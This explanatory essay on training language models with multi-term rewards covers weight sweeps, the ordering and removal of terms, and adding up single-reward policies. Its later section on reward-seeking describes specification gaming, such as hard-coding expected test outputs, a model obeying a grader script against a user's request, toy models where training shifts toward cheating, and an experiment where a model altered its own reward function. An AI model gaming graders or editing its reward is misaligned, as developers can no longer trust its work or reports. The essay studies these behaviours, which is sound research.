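Without gating, halving the weight changed almost nothing. On AIME 2024, the share of responses over the limit rose from 2.1 to 2.5 percent under GRPO, a difference of about two responses out of 480 (Liu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of the 30 problems). Only the lowest weight produced a clear increase, and even then at least 95 percent of responses stayed within the limit. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the share over the limit rose from 0.9 to 2.1 percent under GRPO and from 0.2 to 1.6 percent under GDPO.

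Gating had a much larger effect than cutting the weight to a quarter. It also reduced the early fall in correctness. With gating, lower weights allowed more long responses, whose average share across the five benchmarks rose steadily from 10.7 to 20.2 percent under GRPO and from 4.9 to 13.8 percent under GDPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that gating makes weights more predictable, and this is clearest for GRPO. On AIME, nearly all of GDPO's change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, and the two later reductions added less than one point.

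Accuracy on AIME was 55.4 percent before training. Without gating, it ended between 50.2 and 53.3 percent under GRPO and between 53.1 and 54.7 percent under GDPO, depending on the weight. With gating, it ranged from 53.3 percent at the highest weight to 56.8 percent at the lowest under GRPO, and from 56.0 to 57.7 percent under GDPO, so the extra length improved accuracy somewhat.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the weights to the difference in difficulty between the two terms. The payoffs suggest a more specific reason. Suppose a short response to some problem is correct with probability $p_s$ and a long one with probability $p_l$. With length weight $w$, the long response has the higher expected total reward if

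$$p_l > p_s + w \quad \text{(ungated)} \qquad\qquad p_l > (1+w)\,p_s \quad \text{(gated)}$$

If $p_s$ is 0.3 and $p_l$ is 0.5, the ungated reward favors the short response at every weight in the sweep, because even the smallest weight exceeds the 0.2 gain in accuracy. The gated reward favors the short response at weights of 1.0 and 0.75 and the long one at 0.5 and 0.25. An ungated weight mostly affects how fast responses get shorter, unless it is close to or below the gain in accuracy from longer reasoning. This calculation uses the stated weights, so it applies more directly to GRPO than to GDPO, whose effective weights vary between groups.

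Li and colleagues, who multiply the task reward by a length factor, also found a gradual effect. As they weakened the length penalty, responses grew smoothly longer, while task performance first improved and then leveled off. With the strongest penalty, responses became much shorter, but performance improved little over the original model.

### When the order of learning matters

In exact replicator dynamics, the order in which a developer applies rewards makes no difference. The log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. If training uses reward $R_1$ for time $T_1$ and reward $R_2$ for time $T_2$, the total change is

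$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)} = T_1\left[R_1(y) - R_1(y')\right] + T_2\left[R_2(y) - R_2(y')\right]$$

where the prompt is the same throughout. Exchanging the two stages leaves the sum unchanged. Any effect of order must therefore come from something this model leaves out, such as sampling, shared parameters or the ordinary gradient's preference for common responses.

Sampling alone can make an early drop in a behavior's share hard to reverse. Suppose long answers start at 10 percent, and a first stage gives them 1 point less reward than short ones for 8 units of time. Their share falls to about 0.004 percent. In the exact model, a second stage that gives them 1 point more for the same time would restore them to 10 percent. But with batches of 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, only about one batch in four would at first contain a long answer, and the rest would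 provide no evidence that long answers now earn more reward.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report on a language model, describes a loss of this kind. Supervised training had taught the model to write responses of up to 64,000 tokens. One reinforcement learning run started with a shorter limit and raised it in stages, while another allowed 64,000 tokens throughout. The staged run lost performance early and didn't fully recover it in the final stage, even though that stage also allowed 64,000 tokens. The length limit works much like a reward term here, because a response cut off before its answer can't earn the correctness reward.

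### Removing a term during training

After a developer removes a term, a behavior's frequency depends on its covariance with the terms that remain. In the habit example, removing the penalty leaves correctness as the only reward, so correct answers earn the same reward with or without the habit, and the ratio between them stops changing. The habit settles at 71 percent if the penalty ends at time 1, 60 percent if it ends at time 2, and 35 percent if it ends at time 4. Without any penalty, it would have reached 80 percent.

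A temporary term can therefore have a lasting effect if the remaining reward does not depend on the behavior. If the behavior lowers the remaining reward, the behavior should decline again. In a real network, sampling noise and shared parameters could also make the behavior more or less common.

*Learning When to Think* trained models to decide whether to write out their reasoning before answering, and found that they kept using both modes after a balancing term was removed midway through training. A correct answer earned 2 points without reasoning and 1 point with it, while a wrong answer earned −1 without reasoning and 0 with it. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on this reward from the start, it soon reasoned on every problem. The researchers therefore added a rule to the first stage that lowered the reward for whichever mode made up more than half of the batch. The second stage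 dropped the rule and used the original reward for another 440 steps, and the model still used both modes.

The same reward thus led to different behavior depending on what came before it, and the payoffs may explain why. If the model is correct with probability $p$ without reasoning, it can expect $3p - 1$ points. Before training, the model averaged 37.5 percent across five benchmarks when made to skip reasoning, which gives about 0.13 points. With reasoning it averaged 48.6 percent, which gives about 0.49 points, so always reasoning was the better choice on average.

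After all three stages, 90.1 percent of the answers the model chose to give without reasoning on one benchmark were correct, for an average reward of about 1.7 points. Skipping reasoning may have lasted because the first stage kept it common long enough for the model to learn when it earns more reward. The balancing rule wasn't the only change in the second stage, which also doubled the maximum length and halved the batch size.

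Other experiments replaced the reward or left a term out, and the behavior often disappeared. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) first used supervised training to make a 4-billion-parameter model reason in the language of the question, which it did in 99.4 percent of responses to non-English questions. After 700 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness, whose only penalty was for excessive length, the figure fell to 8.7 percent as the model returned to English.

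A second run included a language term that added up to 0.3 points to any answer for the first 200 steps and then only to correct ones. That run ended at 99.8 percent, with almost the same accuracy as the first run (60.1 and 60.5 percent). The language term determined whether the model kept doing something it already did nearly all the time.

The model may have returned to English because reasoning in English was associated with success. After supervised training, it failed to finish 21.1 percent of its responses to non-English questions, mostly because it got stuck in loops, but only 3.2 percent of its responses to English questions. If English reasoning also finished more often on non-English questions, then English reasoning had a positive covariance with correctness. The two runs also differed in length and batch size, but these differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of 91 points.

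A new reward can quickly erase an earlier gain. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), 20 steps of training with automatically checked rewards raised a model's score to 50.4 on a test of extracting answers from text in Indian languages. The score measures word overlap with the reference answer. Another 20 steps with a reward from a judge model lowered it to 17.7. The researchers then trained the model for 20 steps to imitate the token probabilities of the version from the end of the first 20 steps, with no task reward, and the score rose to 47.1.

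*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trains agents that listen to speech and can call tools before the speaker has finished. When the reward included no bonus for these early calls, they occurred in 21 percent of cases on one measure. Retraining with the bonus raised this to 61 percent, and overall correctness was 80 percent both times. The researchers report that the behavior settled at a level set by the reward weights, because the bonus competed with the larger correctness terms.

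Goblin mentions by OpenAI's models are a less controlled case. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored the words "goblin" and "gremlin", and filtered them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase doesn't show whether the mentions would have persisted through a full training run without the reward.

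## Whether policies trained on single terms add up to the policy trained on the total

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on completeness alone and another on brevity alone. In an idealized setting with a KL penalty, the developer can use these two policies to work out exactly what training on the weighted sum would have produced. This involves adding the changes in log-probability, not the probabilities or the model's weights.

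### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let training maximize the expected total reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Assume the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ has the same value $\lambda$ for every response:

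$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \lambda$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*_R(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_R(x)}$$

where $Z_R(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026) notes that this is the only optimum, because the objective is strictly concave. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results that control theorists had published by 2007.

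Let $\phi_R = \log \pi^*_R - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the change in a response's log-probability, which equals $R/\beta - \log Z_R$. For a weighted sum $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, it follows that

$$\phi_R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x,y) + c(x)$$

where $\phi_k$ is the change from training on term $k$ alone. The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and it only restores the sum of the probabilities to 1.

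### An example with three responses

Suppose a model gives a long, medium or one-line answer, each with probability one third. Both terms have weight 1, and $\beta$ is about 1.44, so each extra point of reward doubles a response's probability relative to the others. The table shows the optimal probabilities, with the change in log-probability in parentheses.

| Answer | Completeness | Brevity | Trained on completeness | Trained on brevity | Trained on the total |
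|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 0 | 61.5% (+0.613) | 7.7% (−1.466) | 25% (−0.288) |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 30.8% (−0.080) | 30.8% (−0.080) | 50% (+0.405) |
| One line | 0 | 3 | 7.7% (−1.466) | 61.5% (+0.613) | 25% (−0.288) |

The log-probability changes for the two terms add up to −0.853, −0.160 and −0.853. Adding 0.566 to each sum gives the last column, apart from rounding.

The probabilities themselves do not add. Each single-term policy makes the medium answer slightly less likely than before, but the policy trained on the total produces it in half of its responses. Adding the two changes in probability would put the medium answer at 28.2 percent, and picking one of the two policies at random for each response would put it at 30.8 percent.

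### How this differs from the split of one update

The split of a single update is exact in any network, but it applies at one policy and doesn't show where training will end. The result above concerns the sum of the end points of separate training runs, whose policies may by then produce very different responses. It holds for any algorithm that reaches the optimum, regardless of the path.

When each response has its own parameter, exact natural-gradient training follows the replicator equation. The solution has the same exponential form as the optimal KL-penalized policy, with training time $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. Stopping at time $t$ therefore gives the same policy as a KL penalty of strength $1/t$, and single-term runs of equal length add up in the same way as single-term KL-penalized policies.

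### What the result requires

The runs must share a reference model and a value of $\beta$, though if term $k$'s run used a different strength $\beta_k$, multiplying its log-probability change by $\beta_k/\beta$ corrects for the difference. Each run must also reach its optimal policy, which requires a network flexible enough to represent that policy.

Without the penalty, the policy trained on completeness would always give the long answer and the policy trained on brevity would always give the one-line answer, so neither would reveal that the medium answer has the highest total. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that without a suitable penalty, any method of combining single-reward policies fails in some cases.

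The sum is exact for whole responses but not for individual tokens. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that in multi-step tasks, the optimal policy's probability of each action is exponential in the best value still achievable after it. That value includes the effect of later choices and isn't linear in the rewards.

Suppose the long and medium answers begin with the same word and the one-line answer begins with another. Adding log-probability changes at each word gives the long, medium and one-line answers probabilities of 26.3, 52.6 and 21.1 percent, instead of the exact 25, 50 and 25 percent. Practical methods have this error because computing the exact distribution would require summing over all possible responses.

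Standard GRPO has a different optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, study the policies at which GRPO would stop changing, ignoring clipping. For large groups, these policies satisfy

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - A(x,y)/(\beta\sigma_R)}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the total reward under the policy itself. The usual exponential is missing because GRPO puts its KL estimate in the loss, where its gradient matches that of the reverse divergence, from the reference model to the policy.

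Dividing by $\sigma_R$ also discards the reward's scale. If a question has only two possible answers, the final policy depends on which one scores higher but not on the size of the gap. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 99.8 percent, provided the reference model gives it a nonzero probability. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty and dropping the division restores an objective like the one above.

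### Averaging the weights of separately trained models

An earlier approach combines the models' parameters instead of their log-probabilities. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of a model on different rewards, averaged the copies' parameters, and compared the resulting trade-offs with those from training on weighted sums of the rewards. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, averaging did slightly worse on news summaries and slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts. Averaging needs only one training run per reward, instead of one for every weighting of the rewards.

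Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks full theoretical guarantees. They prove that it is nearly optimal when the rewards are quadratic and have compatible curvature. They argue that this simplification is reasonable when the models' weights remain close together after fine-tuning.

Later work found cases in which averaging misses the optimum. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters and the rewards

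$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The two rewards peak at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so averaging their solutions gives (2, 0). The equally weighted sum peaks at (2, −0.6), because the second reward falls off more steeply in $y$. Training on 60/40 and 40/60 mixtures of the rewards and averaging those solutions gives about (2, −0.58).

In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, Xie and colleagues got better trade-offs by averaging models trained on mixtures of rewards than by averaging single-reward models. But their method also moves the averaged model further from its starting point, which may account for some of the gain.

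Shi and colleagues prove that when policies are trained with a KL penalty, no weighted average of their parameters may give the best policy for a weighted sum of their rewards. They instead add the policies' log-probabilities at each token. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humor weighted equally, this method achieved 12.8 percent more reward than averaging parameters. Training directly on the sum still balanced harmlessness and humor better than this method did.

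*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* combines log-probabilities during training as well. It gives one model a separate learned prefix for each reward and another for responses that fail on any of them, and subtracts the influence of that last prefix. For three models, it reports average scores on two sets of science questions that are 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points above the best competing method. The 8.0 figure appears to be an arithmetic error, since the individual results imply a lead of about 2.6 points. The prefixes share a network and learn from responses generated by the combined policy, so these results don't show whether separately trained policies add up to the policy trained on the total reward.

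### A direct test

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained policies on single rewards, added the policies' log-probability changes token by token, and compared the result with a policy trained on the combined reward. Most experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model.

One set of policies was trained using GRPO with 20 rewards computed from the text, such as vocabulary diversity, formality and readability. A second set used the same rewards with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. Two other sets used PPO with learned reward models. The combined rewards each had 2 to 16 terms.

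The table gives medians for combinations that used the true reward weights. A reward error of 0 means the combination gained as much reward as direct training, and 1 means its reward was as far off as the reference model's. Relative distance is the KL divergence from the directly trained policy to the combination, divided by the divergence from that policy to the reference model. A value below 1 means the combination is closer to the directly trained policy than the reference model is.

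| Single policies | Combined rewards tested | Reward error | Reward error of a repeat run | Relative distance | Combination closer than reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text rewards, GRPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| 20 text rewards, DPO | 32 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| 4 reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.08 | – | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.22 | – | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

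The repeat runs trained on the same combined reward with a different random seed or prompt order. For GRPO, they covered only nine of the 32 rewards. On those nine, the combination had the same median error as the repeat run, but the repeat run had a lower error on six. Retraining with GDPO on six of the rewards gave an error of 0.09, so normalizing the terms separately changed the outcome no more than a repeat run did.

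Reward alone is a weak test of additivity because, with GRPO, the single-reward policy with the largest weight had about the same reward error as the combination. The distances are more informative because they show that the DPO combinations often reached the right reward with the wrong distribution of responses. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that policies trained on fixed responses may not be able to reproduce the target policy.

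Token-by-token addition was not the main source of error. For three of the GRPO combinations, Hamidieh and colleagues reweighted samples to approximate the exact sum over whole responses. The reward barely changed, and the resulting policy was further from the directly trained one.

The GRPO policies trained for only 28 steps, so they had probably not reached their optima. Additivity might instead hold in short runs because the terms' gradients add exactly at the start and small changes in a network's weights change log-probabilities almost linearly. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence about long runs.

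### Rescaling the combination

The GRPO and DPO results in the table depend on a correction for scale. GRPO's normalization removes the reward's scale, and DPO ignores it because it only uses which response in a pair is better. A policy trained on a sum of many terms therefore moves about as far from the reference model as a policy trained on one term. But a weighted average of the single-term policies' changes is smaller than the individual changes, because they are only weakly correlated and partly cancel.

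If four uncorrelated changes of equal size each have a weight of 0.25, their average is half as large as each one, so the correction doubles it. In general, Hamidieh and colleagues multiply the combination by

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k |w_k|\,G_{kk}}{\sum_{k,l} w_k w_l\,G_{kl}}}$$

where the absolute weights sum to 1 and $G_{kl}$ measures the overlap between the log-probability changes of policies $k$ and $l$ on the reference model's responses. Calculating it requires no training on the combined reward. For sums of four or more terms, it closed most of the remaining gap in reward with GRPO and about half with DPO. The PPO policies needed no correction because their training preserved the reward's scale.

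### Mathematics and tool calling

For mathematics, Hamidieh and colleagues trained one policy on a reward for correct answers and another on a reward for short responses. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 433 tokens, the reference model's median length, and fell steadily to 0 at twice that length. They then trained policies directly on three weighted sums of the two rewards, with weights on correctness and length of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.2 and 0.8.

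On MATH-500, the combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length in all three cases. The better single policy differed by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. When length had at least as much weight as correctness, the combination was also closer to the directly trained policy than a repeat run was.

These figures include the rescaling, although the ideal rule would call for none because GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation in this experiment. The optimizer may explain the discrepancy, since Adam also cancels much of the reward's scale and training lasted only 100 steps.

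The tool-calling experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a reward with two terms. The first was the correctness score of Qian and colleagues, which runs from −3 to 3. The second gave 1 point for reasoning of 1 to 168 words, and its weight in the sum was 0.25, 1, 2.263 or 4. At the lowest weight, the combination of the separately trained policies produced reasoning about as long as that of the policy trained directly on the sum.

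At the three higher weights on short reasoning, the combination without rescaling matched the full gain in reward. At the two highest, however, its reasoning was even shorter than the directly trained policy's, and the two policies' response distributions moved further apart as the weight grew. At every weight, making the weights sum to 1 and then rescaling brought the combination closer to the directly trained policy than either single policy was. But this version recovered less of the reward as the weight on short reasoning increased, and neither version matched the directly trained policy in both reward and response distribution.

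Hamidieh and colleagues left out runs that added a format check to the correctness score. Within 100 steps, a policy trained on the format check alone learned the format, but one trained directly on the sum did not. In these runs, the policies trained on single terms therefore could not have added up to the policy trained on the total.

### Many weight changes, few changes in behavior

The 20 GRPO policies changed the model's weights in nearly orthogonal directions. This doesn't establish that each reward taught the model something different, because even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions.

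The changes in log-probability overlapped much more than the rewards did. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the overlap by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe most of the variation. On the reference model's responses, the log-probability changes had about half the effective rank of the rewards, so training on different rewards had produced partly the same changes in behavior.

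In another set of ten policies, each trained on a different reward model, the log-probability changes of nine policies explained a median of 88 percent of the variation in the remaining policy's changes. Nine of the rewards explained only 50 percent of the variation in the remaining reward. The difference in effective rank was smaller on responses from the trained policies. For the four reward models in the table, the difference appeared only on the reference model's responses.

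This overlap makes some policies predictable even when their reward isn't a weighted sum of the existing policies' rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues score a sample of responses with the new reward and use regression to find the best weights for the existing policies. Coverage, the share of variation that this fit explains on other prompts, indicates whether to trust the prediction.

With GRPO, predictions with coverage above 0.3 recovered a median of 55 percent of the reward gain from direct training, and the others recovered 22 percent. Strengthening the combination helped much less when coverage was low. High coverage can be misleading, since the sample may omit a rare kind of response that exploits the new reward.

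The best prediction was for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, made by combining policies trained on five smaller reward models from the same family. The combination matched the reward gain from direct training. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was closer to the directly trained policy than a repeat training run was. A weighted sum of the smaller models' scores explained 87 percent of the variation in the large model's scores, so this case was close to the linear one. A combination of nine policies trained on reward models from other developers recovered only 60 percent of the gain. Sampling 16 responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward recovered 70 percent.

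## What the trained policy responds to

A model trained on a sum of correctness and format rewards may write correct, well-formatted answers for at least three reasons, which can combine in one model. It may have separate tendencies, each triggered by features that predicted one of the rewards, so that certain problems lead it to use a particular solution method and certain prompts lead it to use the tags. It may represent the total reward, or the grader that computes it, and write whatever it predicts will score well. It may also have habits that merely accompanied reward, such as restating the question.

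Models that learned these different things can respond identically in training and differently elsewhere. Suppose a user asks for a plain answer without tags, but a script in the working folder gives points for tags. A model that learned to write tags on request will leave them out, while one that pursues the grader's approval will include them. A model that habitually restates the question will do so regardless of the request or the script.

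### Credit for the process behind a response

We can treat the policy as a mixture of internal processes, each of which sometimes produces the response. Let $q_m$ be the probability that process $m$ does so, and let $u_{mk}$ be the average score of its responses on reward term $k$. If $q_m$ is proportional to the exponential of a parameter $\eta_m$, the ordinary gradient changes that parameter at the rate

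$$\frac{d\eta_m}{dt} = q_m \sum_k w_k\left(u_{mk} - \bar u_k\right)$$

where $\bar u_k$ is the whole policy's average score on term $k$. The credit splits exactly among the terms. It depends on how common a process is and how well its responses score, but not on what the process computes. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by an AI safety research group, uses a model of this kind to show that training treats motivations the way it treats actions with the same average reward.

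Suppose 6 percent of responses come from separate tendencies toward correctness and format, 4 percent come from reasoning about the grader, and the other 90 percent come from a process that always fails. The first two groups of responses always earn full reward. By the time 99 percent of responses succeed, the ordinary gradient has raised the share from the separate tendencies to 91.5 percent and the share from reasoning about the grader to 7.5 percent, because it reinforces common behaviors more strongly. If the starting shares were 4 and 6 percent instead, the final shares would be swapped. The success rate would follow the same curve in both runs, so a developer watching only that rate couldn't tell which process had become dominant.

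Chance also affects which behavior the policy favors. When Geodesic simulated training on small batches, runs that started with equal shares of two equally rewarded actions often ended up strongly favoring one of them.

Even a small difference in reward can eventually outweigh the starting frequencies of the behaviors. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80 percent of its tasks but could earn full reward on all of them by cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest solution first, and further training then moves it toward cheating.

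If the scoring rule is the same throughout training, a policy with fixed tendencies that fit the rule earns as much reward as one that works out the rule each time. If the rule changes from task to task, and the prompt, the files or earlier feedback reveal the change, the policy that works out the rule earns more. A policy with no information about the grader can't adapt to it.

### The argument that reward need not become a goal

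Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training on reward doesn't generally produce a model that wants reward. In a policy gradient, reward multiplies the score vector, which strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a robot gets reward for putting trash in a bin. If its network was recognizing trash and steering the gripper at the time, the update strengthens those computations. It strengthens computations about reward only if they also helped produce the action.

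The same argument applies when the reward is a sum of several terms. A correctness reward strengthens the computations that solved the problem, and a format reward strengthens the ones that wrote the tags. Each also strengthens whatever tended to accompany those computations. The training program adds the two scores, but the update doesn't require the network to represent the sum.

Turner argued that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. Turner was replying to the counterargument that training selects policies for high reward and should therefore produce policies that aim at it. If the goal is the only red object in every training room, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things.

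Turner also pointed out that theorems guaranteeing that training finds the best policy for a reward assume far more exploration than real training allows. A robot that never presses its own reward button gets no reinforcement for pressing it. If the robot already aims to clean up trash and can foresee that pressing the button would train it to clean less, it has a reason not to press it.

Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The argument is compatible with the existence of such agents, and of agents with weaker motives related to reward, but it implies that high training reward alone is not enough to infer that an agent is a reward optimizer.

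Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, places both sides of this dispute within a behavioral selection model, in which a motivation gains influence if the behavior it causes leads training to reinforce that motivation. Reward-seeking and many context-dependent tendencies meet this condition. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible. According to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations.

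### Policies that learn to look for reward

The strongest reply to Turner is that a simple training algorithm can produce a policy that itself searches for reward. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, and the left one gives more reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards are swapped after training ends, it keeps pulling the left one.

A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn to switch levers after repeated failures if it receives its past rewards as input and the payoffs sometimes swap during training. Suppose the better lever pays 80 percent of the time and the worse one 20 percent. Each failure of the lever that had been better multiplies the odds that the levers have swapped by four. If those odds start at 1 to 100, four failures in a row are enough to make switching the better choice. A network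 that has learned this rule changes levers with no further training.

Although the training algorithm may be an ordinary policy gradient, the resulting policy uses evidence about reward to decide where to find more. This contradicts the claim that such algorithms can produce only fixed habits. It doesn't show that the network would choose a false reward signal over a real payoff, a behavior closer to Turner's definition.

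Another advantage language models have over the robot is that they have read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before reward training begins. A pretrained model may already reason about reward in its first rollouts, and if that reasoning helps the model succeed, the update strengthens the reasoning. Turner has since acknowledged underestimating this advantage in 2022. The original argument was that a policy would develop other aims before it could think about reward.

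Turner now considers reward optimization more likely. Besides the effect of pretraining knowledge, Turner thinks a model might imitate stories about AI systems obsessed with reward, and that developers could easily make a model prioritize reward if they tried. But Turner still predicts that standard training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a model trained on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks altered its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

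Turner also distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended solution that scores well. A model that writes the expected test outputs directly into its program is gaming the specification. It may do so because it pursues reward, or because similar shortcuts worked before.

### When pursuit of reward transfers between tasks

Reasoning about the grader could be useful in mathematics, programming and web search alike, whereas many learned shortcuts work in only one of them. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model. In each environment, a share $p$ of responses involves reasoning about reward. These responses earn $s_R$ on average and the others earn $s_L$, so the expected reward is

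$$p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

An ordinary gradient step on this quantity changes the log-odds of reasoning about reward at the rate $p(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$. Each kind of response also improves faster the more the policy uses it. What the policy learns in one environment partly transfers to others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win by starting with a higher average reward that local habits don't match quickly enough, or by improving fast enough to overtake them. More environments help reward-seeking if it transfers well between them and local habits don't, because it then gains from training in all of them. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win if there were more environments. Plotted against the starting frequency on log-log axes, the number of environments needed formed a nearly straight line.

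A simplified version shows how such a line can arise. Suppose reward-seeking starts with an advantage of 0.2 points in each of $M$ environments, and the advantage shrinks by about 10 percent per unit of time as local habits improve. Suppose also that the tendency to reason about reward transfers completely. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = M\,p(1-p)\,0.2\,e^{-0.1t}$$

Over unlimited time, the shrinking advantage has the same total effect as a constant 1-point advantage lasting $2M$ units. As calculated earlier, the ordinary gradient with that constant advantage takes 108 units to raise a behavior from 1 percent to 50 percent. Reward-seeking that starts at 1 percent therefore needs about 54 environments to reach half of all responses. If it starts at 0.01 percent, it needs about 5,000. Under the natural gradient, starting 100 times lower would only double the number of environments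 needed.

*Physics of RL* presents its model as a source of hypotheses, and some of the model's assumptions favor reward-seeking. For example, it assumes no penalty for reasoning about the grader, although this reasoning can take up tokens and time. One reader objected that if this reasoning succeeds only by drawing on local skills, training may improve those skills directly and never reward the extra step. The model also assumes that improvements in local skill don't help responses that reason about reward, which works against reward-seeking.

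Transfer also favors any other strategy that works in many environments. Doing what the user asked could be as general as doing what the grader rewards. The model compares reward-seeking with narrow local habits, so it doesn't show which of these two general strategies would win.

### Predictions for a summed reward

When the algorithm receives only the total reward, dividing the same total into different terms doesn't change any update. A tendency toward good formatting therefore can't depend on whether the designer listed format separately or included it in another score. It can depend only on which features of responses correlated with the total, unless the model can read the list of terms.

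If two reward terms always receive the same score in training, their weights don't determine how the trained model will later trade one off against the other. Suppose correctness and format receive the same pass-or-fail score, $r$, on every response the model samples. With stated weights of 1 and 0.5, the total is $1.5\,r$. Swapping the weights gives the same total, and hence the same trained model. If that model later has to choose between a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format, its choice can depend on its initial tendencies, how easy each feature was to learn and, if it reasons about the grader, its beliefs about the scoring rule, but not on which term had the larger weight.

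A behavior can persist after its reward ends, as the earlier experiments showed. But a policy that follows the grader's criteria may drop the tags without further training if it finds out that format no longer counts.

The three possibilities also lead to different predictions about a model whose training has ended:

| Change after training | Separate tendencies | Representation of the total or grader | Accompanying habits |
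|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about what the grader rewards change, but the task stays the same | Little change | Behavior follows the new belief | Little change |
| Two features that always went together now conflict | Behavior depends on the strength of each tendency | Behavior depends on which feature the model expects to score | The habit appears when its usual cue does |
| The model learns that one term has ended | The behavior continues | The model may stop at once | The habit continues |

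The first and last rows can't distinguish separate tendencies from accompanying habits. For that, an experimenter has to vary the features in the task.

### Goals with more than one feature

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied features that coincided during training. The agents saw a maze as an image and earned reward for reaching an object such as a red cross. An agent could have learned to seek red things, crosses, or both, although color and shape weren't separate reward terms. Brown and Young trained each agent on one goal, or on two in turn, then placed it in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

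In tests of 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, the agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape generally influenced the agents more than color did. After training on a second goal, agents still placed some value on features of the first, even features the second goal lacked.

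Brown and Young explain these results with a model in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal object's value to a target but doesn't determine how that value is divided between color and shape. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and the target is 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red plus sign then has a value of 2, and training on it adds 1 to red and 1 to plus. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for plus. If the training order is reversed, plus ends at 2 and cross at 1.

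The agents showed order effects, and a feature that appeared in both goals limited how much value they gave to the new feature. But a version of the model that ignored order predicted preferences nearly as well, so order accounted for little of the overall variation. Each agent also came from a single training run, and the preference for shape may be specific to the agents' type of image network.

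This is good evidence for separate tendencies tied to features, at least in small agents that had no information about graders. Similar tendencies can become tied to the wrong feature. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse earned reward for finding cheese. Policies that did poorly in mazes with the cheese away from the corner failed mainly because they went to the corner instead.

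### Selecting a whole policy

Training can also change how often an entire bundle of behaviors occurs, as in the reasoning-language experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. They prove that if a policy is a mixture of fixed component policies and training adjusts only their shares, the share of every component with less than the highest average reward goes to zero. How a component behaves outside training does not affect this result.

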